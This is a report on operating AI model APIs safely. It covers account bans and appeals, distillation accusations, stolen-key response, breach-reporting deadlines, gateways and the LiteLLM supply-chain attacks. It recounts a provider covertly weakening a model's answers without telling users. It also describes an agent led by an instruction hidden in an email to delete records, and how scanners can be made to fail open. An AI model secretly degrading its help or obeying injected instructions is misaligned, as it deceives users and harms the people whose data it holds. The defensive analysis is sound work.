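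Before imposing a sanction, the provider also has to ask who was responsible and whether a milder response would work. If a thief sent the prompts, banning the hospital would punish the victim. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it "where the evidence allows", and then ban the accounts. Anthropic can therefore ban an account without knowing who owns it, which seems reasonable if somebody opened it with a stolen card.

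Automatic refusals act on an alert without first establishing that abuse occurred. That is acceptable when a mistake only denies a user one answer, but most alerts can be false when abuse is rare, so a ban needs better evidence.

### From closer watching to a ban

| Response | Harm it can prevent | Harm to a customer wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Abuse that only shows over time | Strangers may read private prompts |
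| Request for verification | Further use under a false identity | Handing over documents, and losing access if the check fails |
| Tighter quotas | Copying or fraud in bulk | Slow service and failed jobs |
| Switch to a weaker model | Use of the strongest model's dangerous abilities | Worse work |
| Refusal | One harmful answer | One lost answer, or an agent that stops halfway |
| Key revocation | Anything else a thief could do with the key | Every program that uses the key stops |
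| Suspension | All use of the account during an investigation | An outage for all the customer's own users |
| Ban | All later use of the account | An outage with no end date, and possibly lost data |

The order is only approximate. Revoking one of the hospital's three keys would do less harm than cutting the whole hospital's quota for a week. Providers can often reduce the damage from a mistake by acting against one key, workspace or end user instead of the whole account.

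According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on thresholds of violations across the entire API account. If a threshold is a simple count, a deployer with 50,000 users will reach it sooner than one with 500 equally well-behaved users. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, and a member whose own account is in good standing can then request a review.

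### Charges for blocked requests

Anthropic also uses billing as a deterrent. 许 reports that on 24 September 2026 the company resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. It also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract the model's reasoning.

When a classifier blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request only if the classifier is for biology, distillation or frontier LLM development (work on the most advanced large language models). Anthropic says these classifiers had its lowest false-positive rates as of September. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text already streamed.

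The cost of a refused request depends heavily on how much text it contains. Suppose the provider charges $5 per million input tokens, even when it refuses the request. An attacker who tries 100,000 variations of a 2,000-token prompt would pay $1,000 for refusals, while a student with three mistaken refusals of prompts that length would pay three cents. But an agent resends its whole conversation with every request. If the conversation has reached 200,000 tokens, each refusal costs a dollar, and a program that retries 50 times would cost its owner $50.

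Anthropic therefore tells developers to reword a prompt blocked for reasoning extraction instead of retrying it. If Anthropic blocks the reworded prompt too, they should send the request ID to its support staff. The charge is still a small sanction based on an alert alone, so it would be fair to refund customers who turn out to be innocent.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier ban counts in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January version of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The appeal figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's, as quoted in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

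| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Reversals rose about 25-fold between the last two periods, much faster than bans did. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or both.

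The 42,000 reversals equal 0.4% of the bans in that half-year, but the share of bans that were wrong may be higher, because many wrongly banned customers may never have appealed and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals. If 11% of all 11.4 million bans were mistaken, about 1.2 million customers would have lost their accounts unfairly. That is probably far too high, because someone running 5,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but it shows how wide the range of possible error rates is. The figures also cover all of Anthropic's services, so they don't give a separate error rate for API customers.

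Distillation accounts for a small share of all bans. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after their attacks began. At the Alibaba campaign's average of about 470 exchanges per account per day, an account banned after two hours would have collected about 40. Banning that quickly makes sense for an account opened that morning with a suspicious card. It would be much harder to justify for an established hospital with two hours of odd traffic, since someone using stolen credentials might be sending it.

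### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's system card, a document on its abilities and safety, described a hidden restriction. If a request targeted frontier LLM development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model or designing AI chips, Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* quotes the card's original wording, which said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic's safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation were visible.

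Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). At that rate, a provider that handles 10 million requests a day would give about 3,000 weakened answers.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the non-profit Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Howard's objection would apply even if Anthropic told users about the restriction.

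Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguards visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so building robust ones takes time. Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives, but it now called that choice "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

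According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request on the website or in the apps goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user gets a notice. The API blocks the request and returns a category for the refusal, and developers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

Anthropic warned in June that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers, but by September it reported that frontier LLM development was among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates. A visible safeguard can therefore be fairly precise, at least after some months of work, which weakens the case for hiding one. Anthropic could also have gained that time by delaying Fable's release.

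Anthropic's motives make secrecy harder to defend. In its system card, Anthropic says it is concerned about helping other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also cited its ban on building competing systems and the need to protect the American lead in AI chips. Anthropic benefits commercially when rivals get worse help, so outsiders have good reason to scrutinise whom it restricts. They can't do that if the affected users don't know about the restriction.

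### What to tell a flagged customer

Giving reasons helps some offenders. An attacker who sees a refusal learns that one wording has failed and can try another. A provider that lists suspicious request IDs also reveals which requests it didn't notice.

But withholding details hinders a large offender less than an honest customer. A relay with 5,000 accounts can change one thing at a time and see which accounts stay open. The hospital can't experiment this way because it has only one account. It also has evidence that the provider lacks, such as the research plan that explains 40,000 similar prompts. If the provider doesn't tell the hospital which key and which night looked suspicious, the hospital may not know what to explain, or that a thief has its key.

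A sensible compromise is to tell customers the sanction, the rule they are suspected of breaking, and the keys and dates involved, while keeping the detector's features and thresholds secret. The provider could give request IDs only to established or verified customers. It could also delay the explanation briefly if a warning would let someone destroy evidence.

### One day to disprove distillation

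On 24 November 2026, an anonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it wasn't distilling Claude. According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), the user said that Anthropic had accused the company and given it 24 hours to disprove the charge. The user said the company trained no models, and suspected that its regression tests had prompted the accusation. These tests ran automatically whenever the company changed its AI settings, to check that the product still worked.

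Nobody has confirmed the story. The author hadn't published Anthropic's message or posted again in the thread, and Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by 26 November. But the accusation is plausible because regression tests produce the same kind of concentrated, automated traffic as other benchmarks. Several people in the thread suspected a leaked API key instead, which would also explain traffic that the company didn't recognise.

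The company would therefore need evidence that distinguishes three explanations:

| Evidence | Regression tests | Stolen key | Distillation by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The same tests, repeated | Absent from the company's code | Mostly new questions, or many answers to each |
| Timing | Just after changes to the product | No matching entry in the company's logs | Matches its own jobs, but not product changes |
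| Network address | The company's servers | Usually unfamiliar | The company's servers or a relay |
| Use of the answers | Compared with expected results | Unknown to the company | Saved for training |

Repetition may be the easiest to check. If the company ran 2,000 tests 40 times each, it would have sent 80,000 requests but only 2,000 different prompts, far fewer than a distiller would normally want. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Only Anthropic can check whether other accounts sent the same material, so the company can't answer that part of an accusation unless Anthropic describes it.

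KIberblick recommends using separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, logging each key's use, and keeping the test program with its full history of changes. A dated history is especially useful because it would be hard to invent convincingly after an accusation. If the tests ran within minutes of 40 recorded changes, and the suspicious requests match those runs, Anthropic should withdraw the accusation.

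A customer whose key was leaked has a less complete defence. KIberblick notes that Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. But once the customer has revoked the key and fixed the leak, a ban would prevent little further copying.

The company can't prove that it has never trained a model on Claude's answers, because it could have done so on undisclosed machines. In a fair process, Anthropic would first have to identify the suspicious requests. The question would then be whether the company's innocent explanation fits them better than distillation does.

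A customer can revoke a key and export usage records in one day, but may need longer to find the engineer who wrote the tests. Anthropic could give the customer a week and limit it to 1,000 requests a day until then. Even a guilty customer could collect at most 7,000 more answers that week, compared with the roughly 200,000 exchanges a day that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu's campaign. If the suspected harm were a biological weapon, immediate suspension would be reasonable.

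### When a key is stolen or data leaks

Suppose the hospital discovers at 10 a.m. on Saturday 14 November that a thief has been using its letter application's key to open patients' files. It should work in this order:

1. *Contain the theft.* Revoke the key, cancel any batch jobs or agent sessions the thief started, and look for other keys the thief created. Doctors can't draft letters until the application has a new key, but leaving the old one active exposes more patients.
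2. *Preserve the evidence.* Copy the gateway's logs and the server's disk before anyone reinstalls the software. Turn off automatic deletion and ask the provider to keep its own records, some of which it may delete after 30 days.
3. *Measure the scope.* Begin with the earliest date the key could have leaked, which may be weeks before the first odd request. List the files the key opened and the patients they concern.
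4. *Notify.* Tell the provider, the regulator and, where necessary, the patients.

The hospital can revoke the key at once because doing so destroys no evidence, but it should copy the server's disk before wiping it. It should put the new key on a clean machine. If the hospital's logs don't show which files the thief opened, it may have to assume that the thief took every letter accessible with the old key.

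The same order of steps works when data leaks without being stolen. If the housing charity finds that tenants can open each other's chats, it takes the page offline, saves the web server's logs, and then counts the conversations that someone other than their author opened. It should also check whether search engines have stored copies.

### Who must report, and by when

The hospital can't wait for a complete investigation before it notifies anyone, because legal deadlines may already be running.

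| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how personal data is used, here the hospital | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | To the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible; to the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high |
| GDPR | A company processing data on its behalf, usually the model provider | Breaches of that data | To the hospital, without undue delay |
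| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Many hospitals, cloud companies and other important organisations, under national laws | Significant security incidents | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | To the EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
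| California's SB 53 | Frontier model developers | Critical safety incidents | To the state within 15 days of discovery; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the start date, revenue threshold and 72-hour deadline for New York.

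If the hospital became aware of the breach at 10 a.m. on Saturday, its 72-hour GDPR deadline is 10 a.m. on Tuesday. It can send what it knows by then and add details later. A supplier's delay can hold up everyone else, as Mixpanel's did for OpenAI. A contract that requires suppliers to report within, say, 24 hours is clearer than the GDPR's "without undue delay".

The AI safety laws have much higher thresholds. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. A stolen API key or a distillation campaign would rarely qualify, even a campaign with 151 million exchanges.

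Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act requires them to be reported "without undue delay", and a voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Providers report far more often under the US law on child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploaded files against digital fingerprints of known material, and 2,018 came from a classifier for new material.

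## Running the controls in an organisation that uses model APIs

An organisation can revoke a leaked key quickly only if somebody knows who owns it and which programs use it. With three applications, a spreadsheet can hold that information. An organisation with 60 applications, 2,000 staff and contracts with four AI companies usually needs software, most commonly a gateway.

### How a gateway handles a request

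Staff and applications hold keys that the gateway issues, and only the gateway holds the provider's key. When the hospital's letter application needs a letter:

1. The application sends its request to the gateway, using its gateway key.
2. The gateway looks up the key's owner, permitted models and remaining budget.
3. It runs the hospital's own content checks, such as a search for patient names in requests to a provider that has no agreement to process them.
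4. It replaces the gateway key with the provider's key and forwards the request.
5. When the answer arrives, the gateway may check that too. It then charges the cost to the key's owner, writes a log entry and returns the answer.

A thief can't use a stolen gateway key with the provider directly, and the gateway can refuse connections from outside the hospital's network. The hospital can cancel the key without changing anything at the provider, and it can set one budget across several providers.

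But if the gateway sends every request with a single provider key, the provider can't tell the letters from the research, and a suspension caused by one stops both. The hospital should keep a separate provider project for each application behind the gateway and pass its end-user codes to the provider.

Gateway bugs can also be expensive. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used open-source gateway of the same name, reports that a bug in July 2026 broke prompt caching for some customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The share of requests served from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25 and 45%, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Every answer was still correct, so the fault showed up only in the cache statistics and the bill.

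### Direct access and checks inside the provider's service

An organisation can do without a gateway and rely on the provider's own projects, permissions and spending limits. This adds no software to maintain, but the provider screens for breaches of its own rules and doesn't know the organisation's, such as a hospital's ban on sending psychiatric notes to its research workspace.

A third option puts the organisation's checks inside the provider's service. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's subscription for large organisations, has offered this since August. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), Anthropic sends each conversation to a server that the customer or its security supplier runs, and waits for an "allow" or "deny" before the model starts. Customers can use the data-loss scanners they already have from companies such as Netskope and Zscaler, according to the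 same announcement. Nobody has to install anything on staff computers or phones.

| Route | What it can control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | API requests sent through it, to any provider | Chat websites and apps; programs with their own provider keys; AI features in bought software |
| Direct access with project controls | API requests from the organisation's own account | Other providers; personal accounts; breaches of the organisation's own content rules |
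| Inference hooks | Prompts, tool results and, optionally, tool calls in Claude Enterprise products | API requests; Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud; images; Claude's final answers; other companies' models |

The hospital would need a gateway for its letter application and hooks for doctors who use Claude's own apps. Neither would stop a doctor from pasting a record into a free chatbot on her phone. If its provider supports lists of approved network addresses, the hospital can stop programs from bypassing the gateway by approving only the gateway's address. A forgotten provider key would then not work from any other address.

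Hooks have several limits. The customer's server receives text extracted from attachments but no images, so a screenshot of a patient's record passes unchecked. The server can't remove a name and let the rest of the prompt through. Each request contains the whole conversation, so one denied message can cause every later message to fail until the user edits it. On Claude's website, a blocked message doesn't reach the model, but Anthropic still stores it in the saved conversation.

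### How long the checks take

A gateway's record-keeping adds little delay. According to LiteLLM's *Moyai is now open source*, a request used to wait for the gateway's shared data store 22 times and now waits eight times. If each wait took one millisecond, the change would save 14 milliseconds.

Sending text to an outside scanner takes much longer. cdot65's *Design Decisions*, a developer's notes on connecting coding tools to a commercial scanner, puts each scan at about 600 milliseconds. A tenant who asks one question would barely notice the delay, but a coding agent that takes 40 steps, each with one scan before the model call and another before the tool call, would wait 80 × 0.6 = 48 seconds.

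The gateway can hide some of this delay by running the scan while the model works. If the model takes 0.9 seconds to produce its first word, a 0.6-second scan finishes before there is anything to show. This works for a check for abusive questions, but not for one meant to keep patient data inside the hospital, because the provider has already received the prompt by the time the scan finishes.

Checking streamed answers involves a similar choice. Suppose the model writes 80 tokens per second, an answer has 800 tokens, and each scan takes 0.6 seconds. If the gateway holds back the whole answer until it has scanned it, the reader waits an extra 10.6 seconds for the first word. If it scans blocks of 80 tokens, each block takes one second to collect, so the text appears 1.6 seconds late. Each answer then needs ten scans instead of one, and each scan should include the earlier blocks in case harmful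 text crosses a block boundary.

An agent's tool call gains nothing from this method, because the gateway has to check the complete call before the tool runs.

### When the checker fails

Sooner or later the scanner will crash or take too long. A system that *fails open* lets unchecked requests through, and one that *fails closed* stops them. Developers disagree about the default:

- Hooks fail open unless an administrator changes the setting, according to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*.
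- Cisco's guard for coding agents lets an action through when its checker returns a malformed reply, though Cisco's *Fail modes* explains how to reverse this.
- cdot65's coding tool fails open because the developer considers scanning "a guardrail, not a gate".
- The same developer's plugin for agents fails closed, as cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* describes, even though it uses the same scanner.

LiteLLM's gateway leaves the choice to the customer, who can let requests continue when a content check fails (LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable*).

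The right setting depends on how much harm a stoppage would do and whether anyone can undo a mistake. Suppose the scanner is down for an hour, during which the housing charity's chat receives 500 questions, one of which it would have blocked. Failing open risks one bad answer, which the provider's own screening might still stop. Failing closed leaves 499 tenants without help, perhaps including one who faces eviction that day.

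Suppose an agent with write access to the hospital's records attempts 500 actions in the same hour, and one of them is a deletion that somebody requested through an instruction hidden in an email the agent read. Failing open may destroy records permanently, while failing closed delays the agent by an hour. The agent should therefore fail closed, even though its scanner fails as often as the chat's and would have blocked the same share of requests.

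While the scanner is down, the hospital could let the agent keep reading and block only its writes. "Writes" should include anything the agent sends outside the hospital, since it could otherwise email a file it was only allowed to read. A chat that can issue refunds should be treated as an agent. A check meant to keep patient data from an unapproved provider should fail closed even in an ordinary chat.

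Users can also make a checker fail on purpose, for example by attaching a long document. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* warns that conversations sent to the customer's server can reach 10 megabytes, while nginx, a common web server, accepts only one megabyte by default. If the server rejects a conversation for its size, Anthropic counts that as a failure, and if the customer's setup fails open, the prompt goes through unchecked.

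After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server and applies the customer's choice to every request. It waits ten minutes before testing whether the server has recovered. The activity log records that this happened but not which requests went through in the meantime, so the hospital needs an alert for it.

### Everything in one place

A gateway concentrates risk because it holds every provider key and every prompt passes through it. If it stops working, every application stops too. In April 2026, LiteLLM's gateway could freeze for 30 to 120 seconds when customers' databases became briefly unreachable. The monitoring software then classed the gateway as failed and shut it down.

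Security checks can leak keys as well. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that some customer-written content checks returned the entire request, including the caller's credentials, and that the gateway copied the credentials into its logs as plain text. Anyone with access to the gateway's monitoring data could have read those keys.

#### March: a poisoned security tool

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran on its own code. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and any keys stored in a program's settings.

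PyPI removed the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired investigators from Google's Mandiant and released a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt release system. Customers who used the official Docker image, a ready-to-run package, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, wrote more cautiously that the LiteLLM releases "may have exposed" credentials. The figures probably count the organisations at risk, which could be far more than the number that lost anything.

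#### October: a key nobody revoked

The second compromise began on 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running agents (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

An attacker used it 136 days later, on 10 October. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, which gave the attacker control of all the company's code. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a device in its office, but had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to request the release and the other's to approve it.

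The malicious version appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00, froze the PyPI release by 13:23 and removed the Docker images by 14:20, after waking the people who had access to them. It also removed almost everyone from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token it had.

This time the official Docker images were infected too. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the malware took provider keys from the gateway's database and ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems may account for many of these. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to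 see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

#### Reducing the damage

LiteLLM's own system had signed the October release, so checking its signature would not have helped. All the malicious versions disappeared within three hours, so a hospital that waited three days before installing each new version would have avoided both attacks.

Waiting also delays urgent repairs. LiteLLM (2026) announced a private channel for early fixes on 27 October, because attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before customers upgrade. A hospital could keep the three-day rule for ordinary updates and have somebody review each urgent one.

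A firewall that lets the gateway contact only its providers and its own database would have blocked the connections that both sets of malware used to send out stolen data. It wouldn't protect a programmer's laptop with open internet access, so the gateway's keys shouldn't be on laptops. Short-lived tokens would make a stolen database less useful, and turning off prompt logging where nobody needs it would leave less data to steal.

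### Where the published guidance differs

RAND lists supply chain attacks among the threats that firewalls, gateways and separate networks mitigate. The LiteLLM attacks support the advice about firewalls and separate networks, but in both, the attackers got in through the gateway software. An organisation following RAND's list should apply the other entries, such as checks on containers and dependencies, to the gateway itself.

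RAND and OWASP also differ on automatic blocking. For internal systems, RAND recommends software that detects unusual traffic and blocks what may be malicious. OWASP bases the response on how certain the detection is and on the likely harm, and accepts that logging alone is sometimes enough. It would also exempt some uses from rate limits, such as emergency dispatch and medical triage. OWASP's approach suits a hospital better, since blocking traffic there because of a false alarm could delay treatment.

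For agents, RAND advises regular monitoring and auditing, while OWASP specifies what to record for each tool call, including the tool, its target, the identity behind the call and whether a person approved it. The agent must not be able to change these records. For documents that a model retrieves, OWASP recommends logging an identifier and a hash instead of the text, so that the log doesn't become another copy of the patients' files.

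The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the subject as a management problem. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, NIST recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, assign responsibility for each and measure the risks. The framework has no instructions for configuring a key, but LiteLLM's staff already knew in May that they had to revoke the master key. Giving that job to a named person with a deadline might have prevented the October attack at lower cost than any new software.

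### What a small team should build first

Two people looking after the hospital's systems can't do everything at once. This order gives them the cheapest protection first:

1. *Inventory and separate keys.* List every program that calls a model, starting from the providers' invoices because people forget things. Give each program its own key and a named owner. The team can then revoke one key without stopping the other programs.
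2. *Spending caps.* These take minutes to set and limit what a thief can spend.
3. *Central logs.* After a theft, the team can find out what the thief did. With several providers, this is the point where a gateway starts to justify its risks.
4. *Alerts.* A few are enough at first, for example when a key appears at a new network address or an application spends twice its usual amount. They can shorten a theft from weeks to hours.
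5. *Content checks.* These catch mistakes by honest staff as well as attacks, but they also produce false alarms that somebody has to review. Anthropic's hooks have a "shadow mode" that records what the scanner would have blocked without blocking it. Several weeks of that should show whether a rule is usable.
6. *Drills.* The team revokes a working key, switches off the scanner and restores the gateway from a backup. It learns which instructions are wrong while nobody is attacking.

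The team should still revoke one key as a test during the first step, because everything later depends on being able to revoke keys. A charity with one application and one provider can probably complete all six steps without a gateway.

### Measuring whether the controls work

*Time to revoke a key* should run from the first report of a leak until a test request with the old key fails. A measurement that ends when somebody marks the task as finished can miss the error LiteLLM made. The slowest result matters more than the average, because a thief needs only one working key.

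*The share of traffic with a named owner* is easiest to calculate in money. If the month's provider invoices total $9,200 and the gateway's logs assign $8,740 to named owners, the share is 95%. The other $460 came from requests that bypassed the gateway or from keys with no named owner. Comparing the logs with the invoices is important because the gateway has no record of requests that bypass it.

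*Alerts reviewed* should include how long each review took to start and what the reviewer decided. Otherwise, a team could close 200 alerts in ten minutes and count them all as reviewed. If 195 of them were false, the team should change the rules before people stop reading the alerts.

*Planted tests* give the most direct evidence. The team might send 20 prompts containing an invented patient's record and count how many the scanner blocks. Blocking all 20 would still leave considerable doubt, because a scanner that misses 14% of such prompts would do so about one time in 20. The tests should also cover known weak points, such as an oversized document, a screenshot and a request sent while the scanner is off.

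The team should repeat its tests after every gateway update. Version 1.94.0 of LiteLLM began applying each person's own budget to keys shared by a team, and LiteLLM's *v1.95.0* reports that the next version stopped doing so. A hospital that relied on those personal limits would have lost them in a routine upgrade. A test key with a $1 budget would have shown the change the same day.
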